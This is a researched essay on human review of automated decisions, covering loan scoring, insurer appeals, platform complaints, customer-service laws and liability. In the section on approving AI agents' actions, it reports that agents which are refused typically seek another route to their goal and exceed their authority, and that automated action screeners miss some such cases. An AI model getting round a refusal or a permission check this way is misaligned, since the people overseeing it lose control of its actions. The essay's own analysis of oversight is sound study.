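This is an impressive result, and it shows that the algorithm improved the social workers' decisions, since teams could consult it for some families but not for others. A duty of human involvement raises a slightly different question, whether the social workers improved on the algorithm. To test that, Grimon and Mills would have needed a group of families for whom the algorithm decided alone, which was neither legal nor practical. They estimated the comparison instead, and concluded that workers with the tool would probably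 have done better than the algorithm alone, in both efficiency and fairness. I would put less weight on that estimate than on the 21%, but it agrees with the meta-analysis, because the social workers could use what the caller had just told them, which the algorithm did not have.

### What makes review better

People are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, which psychologists call anchoring. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists it among the biases that impede oversight. A bank could counter it by hiding the score until the officer has read the file and recorded a provisional view. This takes longer, since she has to work through every case properly. It also isn't always necessary, because the teams in Grimon and Mills's trial could consult the score during their discussions and still used it well. And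 an officer's first view reflects her own preferences, as it did for the professionals who decided alone in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

Explanations of AI recommendations have helped less than hoped. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence ratings made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, reports an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, showing participants how much each characteristic counted towards a grade didn't prevent discrimination either. The Allegheny County tool gave no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think one might have exposed the fault, but might equally have led workers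 to think they didn't need to check the original records.

Showing reviewers the evidence may work better than explaining the model. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people who check debt cases in which a court may rule for the creditor because the debtor never responded. The assistant cited the relevant passages in the documents. Reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. They made 62% fewer errors about the balance of the debt and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. However, balances and addresses are facts that can be looked up, and the reviewers were using the AI to check documents, not checking a verdict the AI had reached. Such an assistant might be less helpful to an officer who has to judge whether a business will survive.

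Having decided cases without a score probably helped the Allegheny workers, but such experience disappears. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get for the moments when they must take over. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to preserve those skills and to rotate staff to keep them attentive. A bank could have officers decide some cases each week without the system. It should also tell them how their decisions turned out, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they got no such feedback.

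Time matters too, although more time doesn't guarantee better review. Earlier studies cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues link time pressure and complex tasks to excessive reliance on automated advice. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. Participants came up with the idea of selecting cases without being told to, but the researchers recorded how they felt about the work, not how many errors they caught.

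Freedom to disagree is the hardest condition to judge. Nobody can correct an error without it, and the Allegheny workers used theirs well even when they needed a supervisor's approval. But it raises *f* as well as *d*. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, people used their freedom to favour the candidates they liked. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore want organisations to review the overrides as well as the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a more radical change, in which the person and the machine each do the part of the decision they do better instead of both making the whole decision. Only three of the experiments they analysed had tried this, and the results were positive on average but too few to be statistically significant.

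### Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task by taking many actions itself. An agent at the electrician's bank might collect her statements, query a business register, update her file and send the refusal, instead of scoring her. The numbers are much less favourable if the bank wants a person to approve each step. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions and gets each one right 99.5% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, there is a 63% chance that it makes at least one. The reviewer from the first table would catch a given mistake only 30% of the time and would wrongly block about six correct actions. Blocking a harmless action may cause only a short delay, but after six needless delays per task, the reviewer would soon learn to stop blocking actions.

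Most of the 2026 research on whether reviewers correct AI errors concerns software developers, whose coding agents ask permission to run commands and change files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative (a few reports fall into both groups). For instance, a prompt might show a short, routine-looking command that started a script able to do almost anything. These reports show that people can approve an action without any realistic way of knowing what it will do, but they can't show how often approval prevents harm, because nobody files a report when it does.

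A long run of approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust in the agent, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) hypothesizes that developers look less closely at requests as the number in a session grows, but leaves this for others to test. Talk of "approval fatigue" is more confident than the evidence warrants. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that research on oversight consists largely of artificial checking tasks and conceptual arguments, and that too little is known about what overseers actually do.

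*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of how people check an AI agent's work afterwards. When participants were given the usual long list of steps and summaries, they missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. Users' approval of an oversight tool may therefore not show that it helps them catch errors more accurately.

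Some forms of supervision look more feasible than approving everything. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests that an agent should confirm a task's goal and scope with a person before starting, when the person has only one thing to think about. It also suggests matching permissions to risk, so that low-risk actions go ahead, risky ones need approval and some are never allowed. The bank's agent could then read the electrician's application freely, but it would have to ask before sending a refusal and would be unable to close her account. Selecting actions for review, like selecting cases, gives the reviewer a handful of requests that deserve attention instead of 200 that mostly don't.

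*Let the Agent Do It?* points out, however, that an agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than anyone asked. After a refusal, an agent will typically look for another way to reach its goal. If the officer stops it from querying one database about the electrician's husband, it may try another. Several coding tools already use a second AI to screen actions before they reach a person. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites tests in which such automated reviewers missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

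The remaining option is to make mistakes reversible. If the system saves checkpoints, a supervisor doesn't have to catch every problem in advance. An analyst who notices a fault on Thursday, for example, can restore Monday's files. This works for records and drafts, but not for a payment that has left the bank or a refusal that has already led the electrician to lose her van. Actions like these are still worth delaying for a person's approval, but there need to be few enough of them that the reviewer can read each one.

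## Whether people can reach and use a human review

Review on request protects only the people who ask for it. Health insurers in the United States and online platforms in Europe publish figures on what happens to those people, but the figures contain very little information about people who don't ask.

### Appeals against health insurers

The most complete figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which 33 million people receive Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. For many treatments, the insurer must give approval in advance. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests for approval in full or in part in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a US health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of these denials, up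 from 7.5% in 2019, and 80.7% of the 2024 appeals succeeded at least partly.

The figures include denials in which AI played no part, so they show how well an appeal route works but not how often AI is wrong. A bill in Congress would require these insurers to report how many requests they approve or deny using technology such as AI.

In 2025, 67% of appeals succeeded, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). This figure covers only the largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests, so it doesn't necessarily show a fall from the earlier 80.7%. Insurers didn't have to publish how many appeals they received, so nobody can calculate from these reports what share of patients appealed.

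The same analysis found lower success rates in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes (47%), and in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace (43%). One possible reason for the difference is that when a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. A government inspector has suggested that this encourages insurers to look more closely the first time.

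### Two readings of a high reversal rate

The 2024 figures could mean that review works well for those who use it. In that case, people with good cases appeal and win, and most of the others accept a denial that was correct. The figures could also mean that insurers wrongly deny care on a large scale and most of their mistakes stand because few people ask for a review.

The figures fit both. People appealed about 470,000 denials and won about 380,000 of those appeals. Nobody challenged the other 3.6 million denials. The table shows how much the result depends on the share of these unchallenged denials that a reviewer would also have reversed.

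| Unchallenged denials a reviewer would reverse | Wrong denials left standing | Share of all wrong denials that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 363,000 | 51% |
| 40% | 1.45 million | 21% |
| 80.7%, as among appeals | 2.93 million | 11.5% |

More generally, the share of all denials that a reviewer would reverse is

*a × r + (1 − a) × u*

where *a* is the share appealed, *r* is the share of appeals that succeed, and *u* is the share of unchallenged denials that would also have been reversed. The first part comes to 9.3%. Since *u* could in principle be anything from 0 to 100%, the total could be anywhere from 9.3% to 97.8%. Neither extreme is believable, but the appeal figures alone can't narrow the range.

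A regulator could have doctors re-examine a random sample of unchallenged denials to get a better estimate of how many were wrong. Until that happens, the fact that few people appeal is a good reason to require human review before a denial, as California's SB 1120 does.

A reversal also doesn't prove that the first decision was careless. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a required document, which the doctor could then send with the appeal. Even so, the patient had to wait for treatment. Some insurers reverse so many denials that they could surely do more before denying a request. Centene reversed 95.5% of the denials that people appealed in 2024. If missing documents explain most of those reversals, Centene could have asked for the documents before it denied the requests.

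### How the choice of cases changes the figure

Suppose two banks each refuse 10,000 applicants, 1,000 of them wrongly, and both have reviewers who never make a mistake. The first bank hides its appeal form, so only 100 of the wrongly refused applicants and 25 others appeal. Its reviewers reverse 80% of the refusals they see, but 900 wrong refusals remain. The second bank puts an appeal button in every refusal letter, and 800 wrongly refused applicants and 3,200 others appeal. Its reviewers reverse only 20% of the refusals they see, but just 200 wrong refusals remain. The second bank protects its applicants far better, although someone comparing only the reversal rates might think its reviewers were too reluctant to overturn refusals.

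Figures from traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, partly fit this pattern. In 2022, people appealed 19.6% of denials for certain ambulance journeys and won 26.3% of those appeals. For certain medical equipment, they appealed only 1.5% of denials but won 63.9% of the appeals. Hospital outpatient services don't fit the pattern, because people appealed only 6.6% of denials and won just 22.2% of the appeals. The kind of service clearly matters too, so a low appeal rate doesn't guarantee strong appeals.

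### Complaints to online platforms

The European Commission reports in *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) that users challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems and that platforms reversed 30% of them. The Commission presents this as a success for users, but it doesn't give the share of all moderation decisions that users challenged. The 30% also isn't a success rate for human review, because the Digital Services Act lets platforms automate much of the complaint handling.

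Platforms differ widely in how often they reverse a decision after a complaint. Using the platforms' own reports, Maynard calculates in a personal blog post, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, that they reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the complaints with a disclosed outcome in the second half of 2025. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. A seller disputing a removed product listing has a very different case from someone disputing a removed video, so these rates don't show which platforms moderate better.

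Platforms can also restrict people who repeatedly file clearly unfounded complaints, and YouTube did so about 1.5 million times in those six months. This leaves reviewers more time for stronger complaints, but it could discourage users who are unsure whether their complaint is good enough.

Very few people take their complaint to an outside body. Maynard counts about one out-of-court dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints decided, and finds that 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision went against the platform. The records of one such body suggest that this percentage may be a poor measure of moderation quality. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026, about 88% of them in the user's favour. But in 72% of all decisions, the platform had not supplied the disputed content, so the Centre decided for the user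 by default without reviewing it.

When the Centre did see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Even this figure mixes different disputes:

| Decisions included | Share in the user's favour |
|---|---|
| All decisions, including defaults | 88% |
| All cases where the Centre saw the content | 59% |
| Platform left up a post that the user wanted removed | 63% |
| Platform removed the user's own content | 52% |
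| Platform suspended the user's account | 35% |

People with suspended accounts had the most trouble getting a real review. More than 5,000 of their disputes qualified, but platforms supplied the necessary content in fewer than 150. In the rest, the human reviewer had no content to review, so the user could get only a default decision. Default decisions don't bind the platform, and the Centre often doesn't find out whether the platform complied.

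The process can work when the platform cooperates. Facebook removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude even though the nipples were blurred, as its rules required. The photographer complained to the Centre in December 2025, the Centre disagreed with Facebook, and the photo was back by March. That is a long wait for someone who sells pictures, and it would be much worse for a driver whose only income depended on a suspended account.

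### Whether people feel fairly treated

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether Americans consider a human judge fairer than an algorithm. In September 2020, 1,710 people each read a story about a man who sought a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and who lost in every case.

The researchers randomly varied who decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether an outsider could trace how much each factor had counted in the decision. In hearings before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure on a scale from 1 to 7. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story.

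| Change to the procedure | Effect in 2020 | Effect in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| An outsider can trace the reasoning | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the second experiment, a hearing and traceable reasoning together raised fairness ratings about as much as using an algorithm lowered them. People would therefore rate an algorithm that offered both about as fair as a human who offered neither. A human who offered both would still be rated fairest, but that option is often unavailable. The electrician's realistic alternative to a machine may be a loan officer who never speaks to her and sends a standard letter.

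Chen and colleagues found no clear evidence that a hearing helped less when an algorithm conducted it. To help explain participants' views, the researchers also asked them to rate the decision-maker's accuracy, thoroughness and understanding, and whether the person affected by the decision would feel he had a voice. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for about 29% of the gap between human and algorithm, beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, understanding for 12% and voice for only 2%.

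These percentages depend on statistical assumptions that nobody can check, but they are some evidence against the view that people mainly want another human to understand them. They also suggest that the gap could shrink if people learned that an algorithm was more accurate. However, the stories had already described both decision-makers as highly accurate, so telling people may not be enough.

In a smaller experiment for a master's thesis, Jung compared human and algorithmic decisions, with and without an explanation, among 336 people. Participants rated the two about equally fair and trusted the algorithm more. A sample of that size could easily miss a difference of half a point, so I would give this result much less weight.

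Participants in Chen and colleagues' study judged how an imaginary algorithm treated someone else, at a time when few people had held a long conversation with a capable chatbot. People who now use one every day might be more comfortable explaining themselves to a machine, though frustrating experiences, such as arguing with a chatbot over a refund, might make them less so. An experiment with current systems would ideally use participants' own disputes and let them talk to the system.

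### Feeling fairly treated and getting the right result

John lost in every version of the story, so the hearing improved people's opinion of the procedure but not his result. A bank could likewise have a sympathetic employee listen to the electrician for 20 minutes, thank her for explaining her parental leave and confirm the refusal. She might feel better treated, but she still wouldn't have a van. An automated check that found the mistake overnight and approved the loan would give her the right result, although she might feel that nobody had listened.

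Feeling fairly treated is valuable in itself, and Chen and colleagues cite research showing that people are more willing to accept decisions they consider fair. But this could make errors harder to find, because a wrongly refused applicant may accept the decision and never appeal if the bank was kind to her. High satisfaction and few appeals could mean that a bank makes good decisions or only that it handles refusals well, and surveys can't show which.

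### Laws that give customers access to a person

Being able to talk to a person may help people discover that they can ask for a review. Spain's Law 10/2025 on customer service, published on 27 December 2025 (BOE, 2025), gives consumers the right to talk to one. It covers basic services such as energy, water, transport and post, as well as large companies in other sectors. Banks and telecoms companies follow their own sector's rules first. The electrician might not qualify anyway, because the law protects consumers and she wants the van for her business.

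Companies may use chatbots and recorded menus, but not as the only form of customer service. A customer must be able to ask for a person at any point. If that person doesn't help, the customer can ask for a supervisor or a quality department, who must respond during the same call or, if a transfer would take three minutes or more, on the same working day. Companies may not cut off a call because the wait is too long, and they have to prove that they comply. According to the law firm Monlex, they have until 28 December 2026 to adapt.

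California's AB 1609 takes effect on 1 January 2027. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) describes a right to reach a human within 15 minutes of asking, or to get an appointment within one business day. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) describes a slightly softer duty to try to connect the customer within 15 minutes or call back. As of July, the bill covered only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to MATR's *Proposed Calif. law prioritizes human customer service agents over AI* (2026).

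US federal law gives customers no general right to reach a human. The consumer advocate Elliott (2026) criticises this omission in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*. The *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill from senators of both parties, would create such a right. A business using AI for customer service would have to say so at the start of each conversation and, on request, "immediately transfer" the customer to a human in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, would enforce these requirements.

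The bill is also meant to protect jobs by penalising companies that move call centres abroad. Senator Gallego's office lists the CWA, a communications workers' union, among the bill's supporters. In June 2026 both the Senate version (wtfvote.us, *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*) and the House version (*H.R. 4954 (119th) Bill Overview*) were still in committee. Both will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

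### Waiting times and cost

Mitchell (2025), in *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support*, reports that industry analysts expect the federal bill to lengthen queues and raise costs, which companies may pass on to customers. The analysts also doubt that regulators could enforce the rules on location, since a company can route a call from the Philippines through Kansas. A right to a human also does little about other obstacles, such as a subscription that is deliberately hard to cancel.

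The effect on queues depends heavily on the time limit. Suppose 60 customers an hour ask for a person and each conversation takes ten minutes on average. Ten employees would be talking all the time and the queue would keep growing. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that calls arrive at random and nobody hangs up, gives these results for larger teams:

| Employees | Average wait | Customers waiting over 3 minutes | Customers waiting over 15 minutes |
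|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6.8 minutes | 51% | 15% |
| 12 | 2.2 minutes | 25% | 2% |
| 15 | 0.2 minutes | 2% | Almost none |

Spain's rule is ambiguous because it requires companies to answer 95% of requests for a person "on average" in under three minutes. If only the average wait must be under three minutes, 12 employees are enough. If 95% of customers must each wait less than three minutes, the company needs 15. California's limit takes fewer staff to meet, because even 11 employees would reach 85% of callers within 15 minutes and could call the others back.

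The American bill is the harshest on small companies. It requires companies of any size to transfer customers to a person "immediately", so a shop with one employee and a chatbot would have to respond at once whenever a customer asked. A threshold like the one in California's July draft would solve this. For large companies, the cost depends partly on how well their chatbots work, since customers whose problems are already solved have little reason to ask for a person.

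Zeus Kerravala, an analyst Mitchell quotes, thinks such laws are unnecessary because the market usually corrects the problem. He says some online banks started without live agents and added them because customers wanted them. That is a fair argument where customers can easily leave, but it doesn't help the widower who can't get past the chatbot to close his late wife's phone account.

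## Who answers when a reviewed decision is wrong

People often defend human review by saying that somebody must answer for mistakes. Suppose a loan officer confirms the refusal of the electrician's loan, and everyone later agrees that it was wrong. The officer's name is on the decision, but the electrician may still not get an explanation, or compensation for the €6,000 in work she lost because she had no van. In *AI Liability in Europe*, Botero Arcila (2023) considers a similar case, in which a hiring tool discriminates while a human resources employee supervises it, and asks whether the developer, the company that bought the tool, or the employee should compensate the victim.

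### One refusal and four parties

Suppose the company that built a bank's loan-scoring model noticed in testing that gaps in income lower the score sharply, and mentioned this on page 60 of the manual. Nobody at the bank read that far. A risk manager set the cut-off to keep defaults under 3%, using figures on defaults but none on people wrongly refused. The loan officer had four minutes to review the file, and the screen showed the words "irregular income".

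| | What they knew | What they could change | What they might have to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | How the model treats income gaps, but nothing about her | The model, for every lender that uses it | Probably nothing to her; to the bank, whatever their contract says |
| Bank (deployer) | That the model would refuse some good applicants, but not which ones | The choice of model, the officers' time and powers, the refusal itself | Compensation or a fine, if it broke the law |
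| Manager | The expected default rate at each cut-off | The cut-off, and which files officers see | Usually nothing to her; perhaps a bonus or a job |
| Loan officer | Two words on a screen | This one refusal, at least on paper | Usually nothing to her; perhaps a job |

The officer was the only person who handled her case but knew the least about why her score was low. The provider's engineers, who had never heard of her, understood the fault best. A legal inquiry limited to the officer's conduct will find a small lapse at most. Some countries also hold named senior managers in finance personally responsible for their part of the business, and these managers could include the person who set the cut-off.

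Companies that use AI seem unsure who is responsible when a reviewed decision is wrong. For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK. Ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility, ten said they had to take other companies' compliance on blind faith, and three regarded the provider or developer as accountable for the system. The researchers found their interviewees through their own contacts, so the numbers are weak evidence about industry as a whole. But if a bank's staff think the provider is responsible for the model while the provider thinks the bank is, a customer with a complaint could spend a long time being sent from one to the other.

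### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think there may be nobody to blame, even in principle. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the common idea that people are responsible only for what they control, which means they know the relevant facts and can choose what to do. This idea works well for ordinary machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does when it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't.

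A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. Nobody gave the lift a wrong command. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the failure either, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. In such cases nobody has enough control to be blamed fairly, which Matthias calls the *responsibility gap*. He thinks society must either accept the gap or give up such machines, and he considers giving them up unrealistic.

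Matthias rejects the idea of filling the gap with a human reviewer in a footnote. His example is a system that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. No expert is available there to verify the results, and if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. This argument is less convincing for a bank, which employs loan officers and may want the machine for speed. Still, a reviewer who examines each case well enough to answer for it does much of the work that the machine was supposed to save.

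The responsibility gap is also narrower than it first appears. Many credit-scoring models stay fixed between updates, and a tester could have found out in an afternoon how this one treats seven months without income. Someone who could easily have found a fault and didn't look is negligent, which is a familiar kind of responsibility. Matthias's argument fits AI agents better, since nobody can list in advance every action they may take, but a company still chose to let an unpredictable system deal with its customers. Even when nobody is to blame, the victim can still be compensated. Matthias notes that societies already spread the cost of some accidents through insurance and taxes.

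### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to prevent the gap through design. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners wanted "meaningful human control" but lacked a detailed account of what it meant. Like Baum and Laux, they think a person "in the loop" may control very little, and they propose two necessary conditions for real control.

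*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. They illustrate this with an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It gave the right answers until it was shown a husky in the snow, which it got wrong. The electrician's score has the same defect because it depends on the gap in her income, not the reason for it.

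*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave the moral decisions to commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The bank has the same problem if the provider's engineers know about the income gaps but the loan officer who signs the refusals doesn't.

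Neither condition requires a reviewer for each decision. A risk manager who understood how the model handles gaps, and accepted that she would have to answer for it, could satisfy the tracing condition without reviewing any files, while adding ten officers who know nothing about the model would not satisfy it. This makes the account more useful than a rule that a human must approve everything. But somebody still has to decide whose reasons count, and a borrower may not think a bank's reasons for refusing a loan are good ones. Control doesn't guarantee decent conduct either. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon in an unlawful attack is fully in control of it, and so is a bank that deliberately refuses new parents, though in both cases it is clear whom to blame.

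### The moral crumple zone

When the people held responsible for a system have little control over it, blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls this a *moral crumple zone*. While a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of its nearest human operator.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But a valve had jammed open, the control room had no direct reading of the water level in a crucial tank, and the plant's managers had ignored trouble with clogged filters for weeks. The operators made the accident worse, but they had wrong information from a control room that other people had designed.

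Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The software failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time, didn't work while Uber's software was driving. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Video showed the driver looking down just before the crash, so she was partly to blame. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber settled with members of the victim's family, and prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the company.

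Elish writes about public blame in the United States rather than legal liability, and a few famous accidents can't show how common the pattern is. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Both the lawsuits and the press blamed the machine or its manufacturer. The technicians couldn't see the fault, and by the time the story became public, months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the software.

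A wrongly refused loan won't make the news, so the bank officer who reviewed it is more likely to be blamed in a disciplinary meeting than in the press. Someone will ask him why he didn't notice the parental leave, but probably not why he had only four minutes for the review.

### Holding the organisation responsible

The most practical answer is to hold the bank responsible for a wrong refusal, whether or not an employee opened the file, without needing to find a guilty individual. The bank chose the model, makes money from it and can stop using it.

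European data protection law already works largely this way. In a case about the German property company Deutsche Wohnen, the Court of Justice held that an authority can fine a company without first identifying the person who committed the infringement (quoted by datenrecht.ch). IAPP's *The CJEU rules on the liability of controllers* adds that the company's managers need not have known about the infringement. The authority must still show that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

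The CJEU applied similar reasoning to compensation in *GP v juris GmbH*. A lawyer kept receiving marketing from a legal database company after objecting to it, and the company blamed someone who had not followed instructions. According to William Fry's *Train, Don't Blame! Postal Marketing under the GDPR*, the Court held that a company can't escape liability just by blaming someone acting under its authority. The company must also check that its employees follow its instructions (kliemt.blog, 2024). The claimant still has to prove that the breach caused actual damage, which is often difficult.

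The best-known case about automated customer service is Canadian. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but another page on the airline's website said they couldn't apply after travelling. An employee who reviewed Moffatt's complaint admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not refund the difference, and Moffatt had to bring a claim.

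In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the website, and that customers had no reason to check one part against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

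This small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault. People sometimes overstate its reach. Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so a company that tested its chatbot thoroughly might win a similar case. It is also much easier to prove that a statement about refunds was false than that a bank misjudged somebody's ability to repay.

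### Product liability and the withdrawn AI directive

The electrician might prefer to sue the company that built the model. The new EU rules on defective products, in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), cover products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) moved the start one day earlier. Like other directives, Directive 2024/2853 works through national law.

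The directive explicitly counts software as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it wasn't negligent, and the recitals published by the Council of the EU (2024) treat AI providers as manufacturers. The recitals also partly answer Matthias, because a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. The manufacturer is exempt if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

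Having a human reviewer does little to protect the manufacturer from liability. Suppose medical software recommends ten times the right dose of a drug, a nurse confirms it and the patient is injured. Under Article 13, the manufacturer owes the patient no less because the nurse also made a mistake, although national law may let it recover part of the money from the hospital. The recitals also treat lapses of concentration as foreseeable, so the manufacturer can't safely assume that the nurse will always pay attention. But when the injured person was supervising the system, such as a patient checking the doses from an insulin pump, the manufacturer may owe less if that person was at fault.

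None of this helps the electrician, because her lost work is a purely economic loss. The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and data, with exceptions for professional use. Purely economic loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. The consequences of most wrong decisions about credit, jobs and insurance premiums are also economic losses.

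The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have been more relevant because it covered fault-based claims for any type of damage. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, it would also have made causation easier for victims to prove by creating a presumption that the defendant could rebut.

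However, the German think tank cep points out that the proposal excluded claims in which an AI system had only provided information for a decision. If a loan officer made the final decision, the electrician might therefore have lost the directive's help. This would have given a bank a reason to have an employee make the final decision, even if the employee added nothing to the model's assessment.

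The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its AI liability proposal, and published the formal notice on 6 October. It foresaw no agreement and said it would consider a new proposal or another approach, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). Some blamed pressure from the United States, whose vice president had just criticised EU regulation while in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. Fault-based claims now generally depend on each country's law (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

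### Does adding a reviewer move liability?

An employee who reviews a decision seldom has to compensate the customer if it is wrong, because employers are generally liable for what their staff do at work. Adding a reviewer can still shift the loss in other ways.

Responsibility can shift from the provider to the bank. If the provider's manual instructs lenders to have a competent person check every refusal, and the bank allows four minutes for each check, the provider can argue that the bank caused the loss. Contracts may also make the bank responsible explicitly, which is the kind of shift the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained about.

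The loss can also shift from the bank to the electrician. If the officer only rubber-stamped the refusal and the bank had no valid exception, the bank breached Article 22 of the GDPR, and she can claim compensation for any loss this caused. If he really reviewed it, Article 22 doesn't apply and she has to find another breach, such as the use of inaccurate data. In a negligence claim, the bank can also cite its trained reviewers as evidence of reasonable care. She may therefore bear the loss because a person was involved. That is defensible if the review was good, since nobody can promise applicants a perfect decision, but much harder to defend if the review was a formality. Wagner's proposal to treat quasi-automated decisions as automated would help applicants in the second case.

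Human review occasionally makes her claim easier. If the file contained proof of her leave and the reviewing officer ignored it, she can point to a specific person's careless act, for which the bank is liable. That is simpler than proving a fault in a statistical model whose workings she has never seen.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits through a scheme known as Robodebt. Software compared people's annual income in tax office records with the income they had reported each fortnight to the benefits agency, Centrelink. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't supply other evidence, the software spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

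For example, someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose her job, and claim benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her average over the whole year is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she wrongly appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

Before the scheme, compliance officers had usually investigated such mismatches and could contact employers. Robodebt removed most of that work and left people to disprove debts that were sometimes several years old. But officials designed the scheme and ministers approved it. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this kind of averaging did not fit the legislation, which based benefits on fortnightly earnings. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal cancelled individual debts for the same reason. The government didn't appeal those decisions but kept averaging everyone else's income, so review on request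 helped only the few people who got that far.

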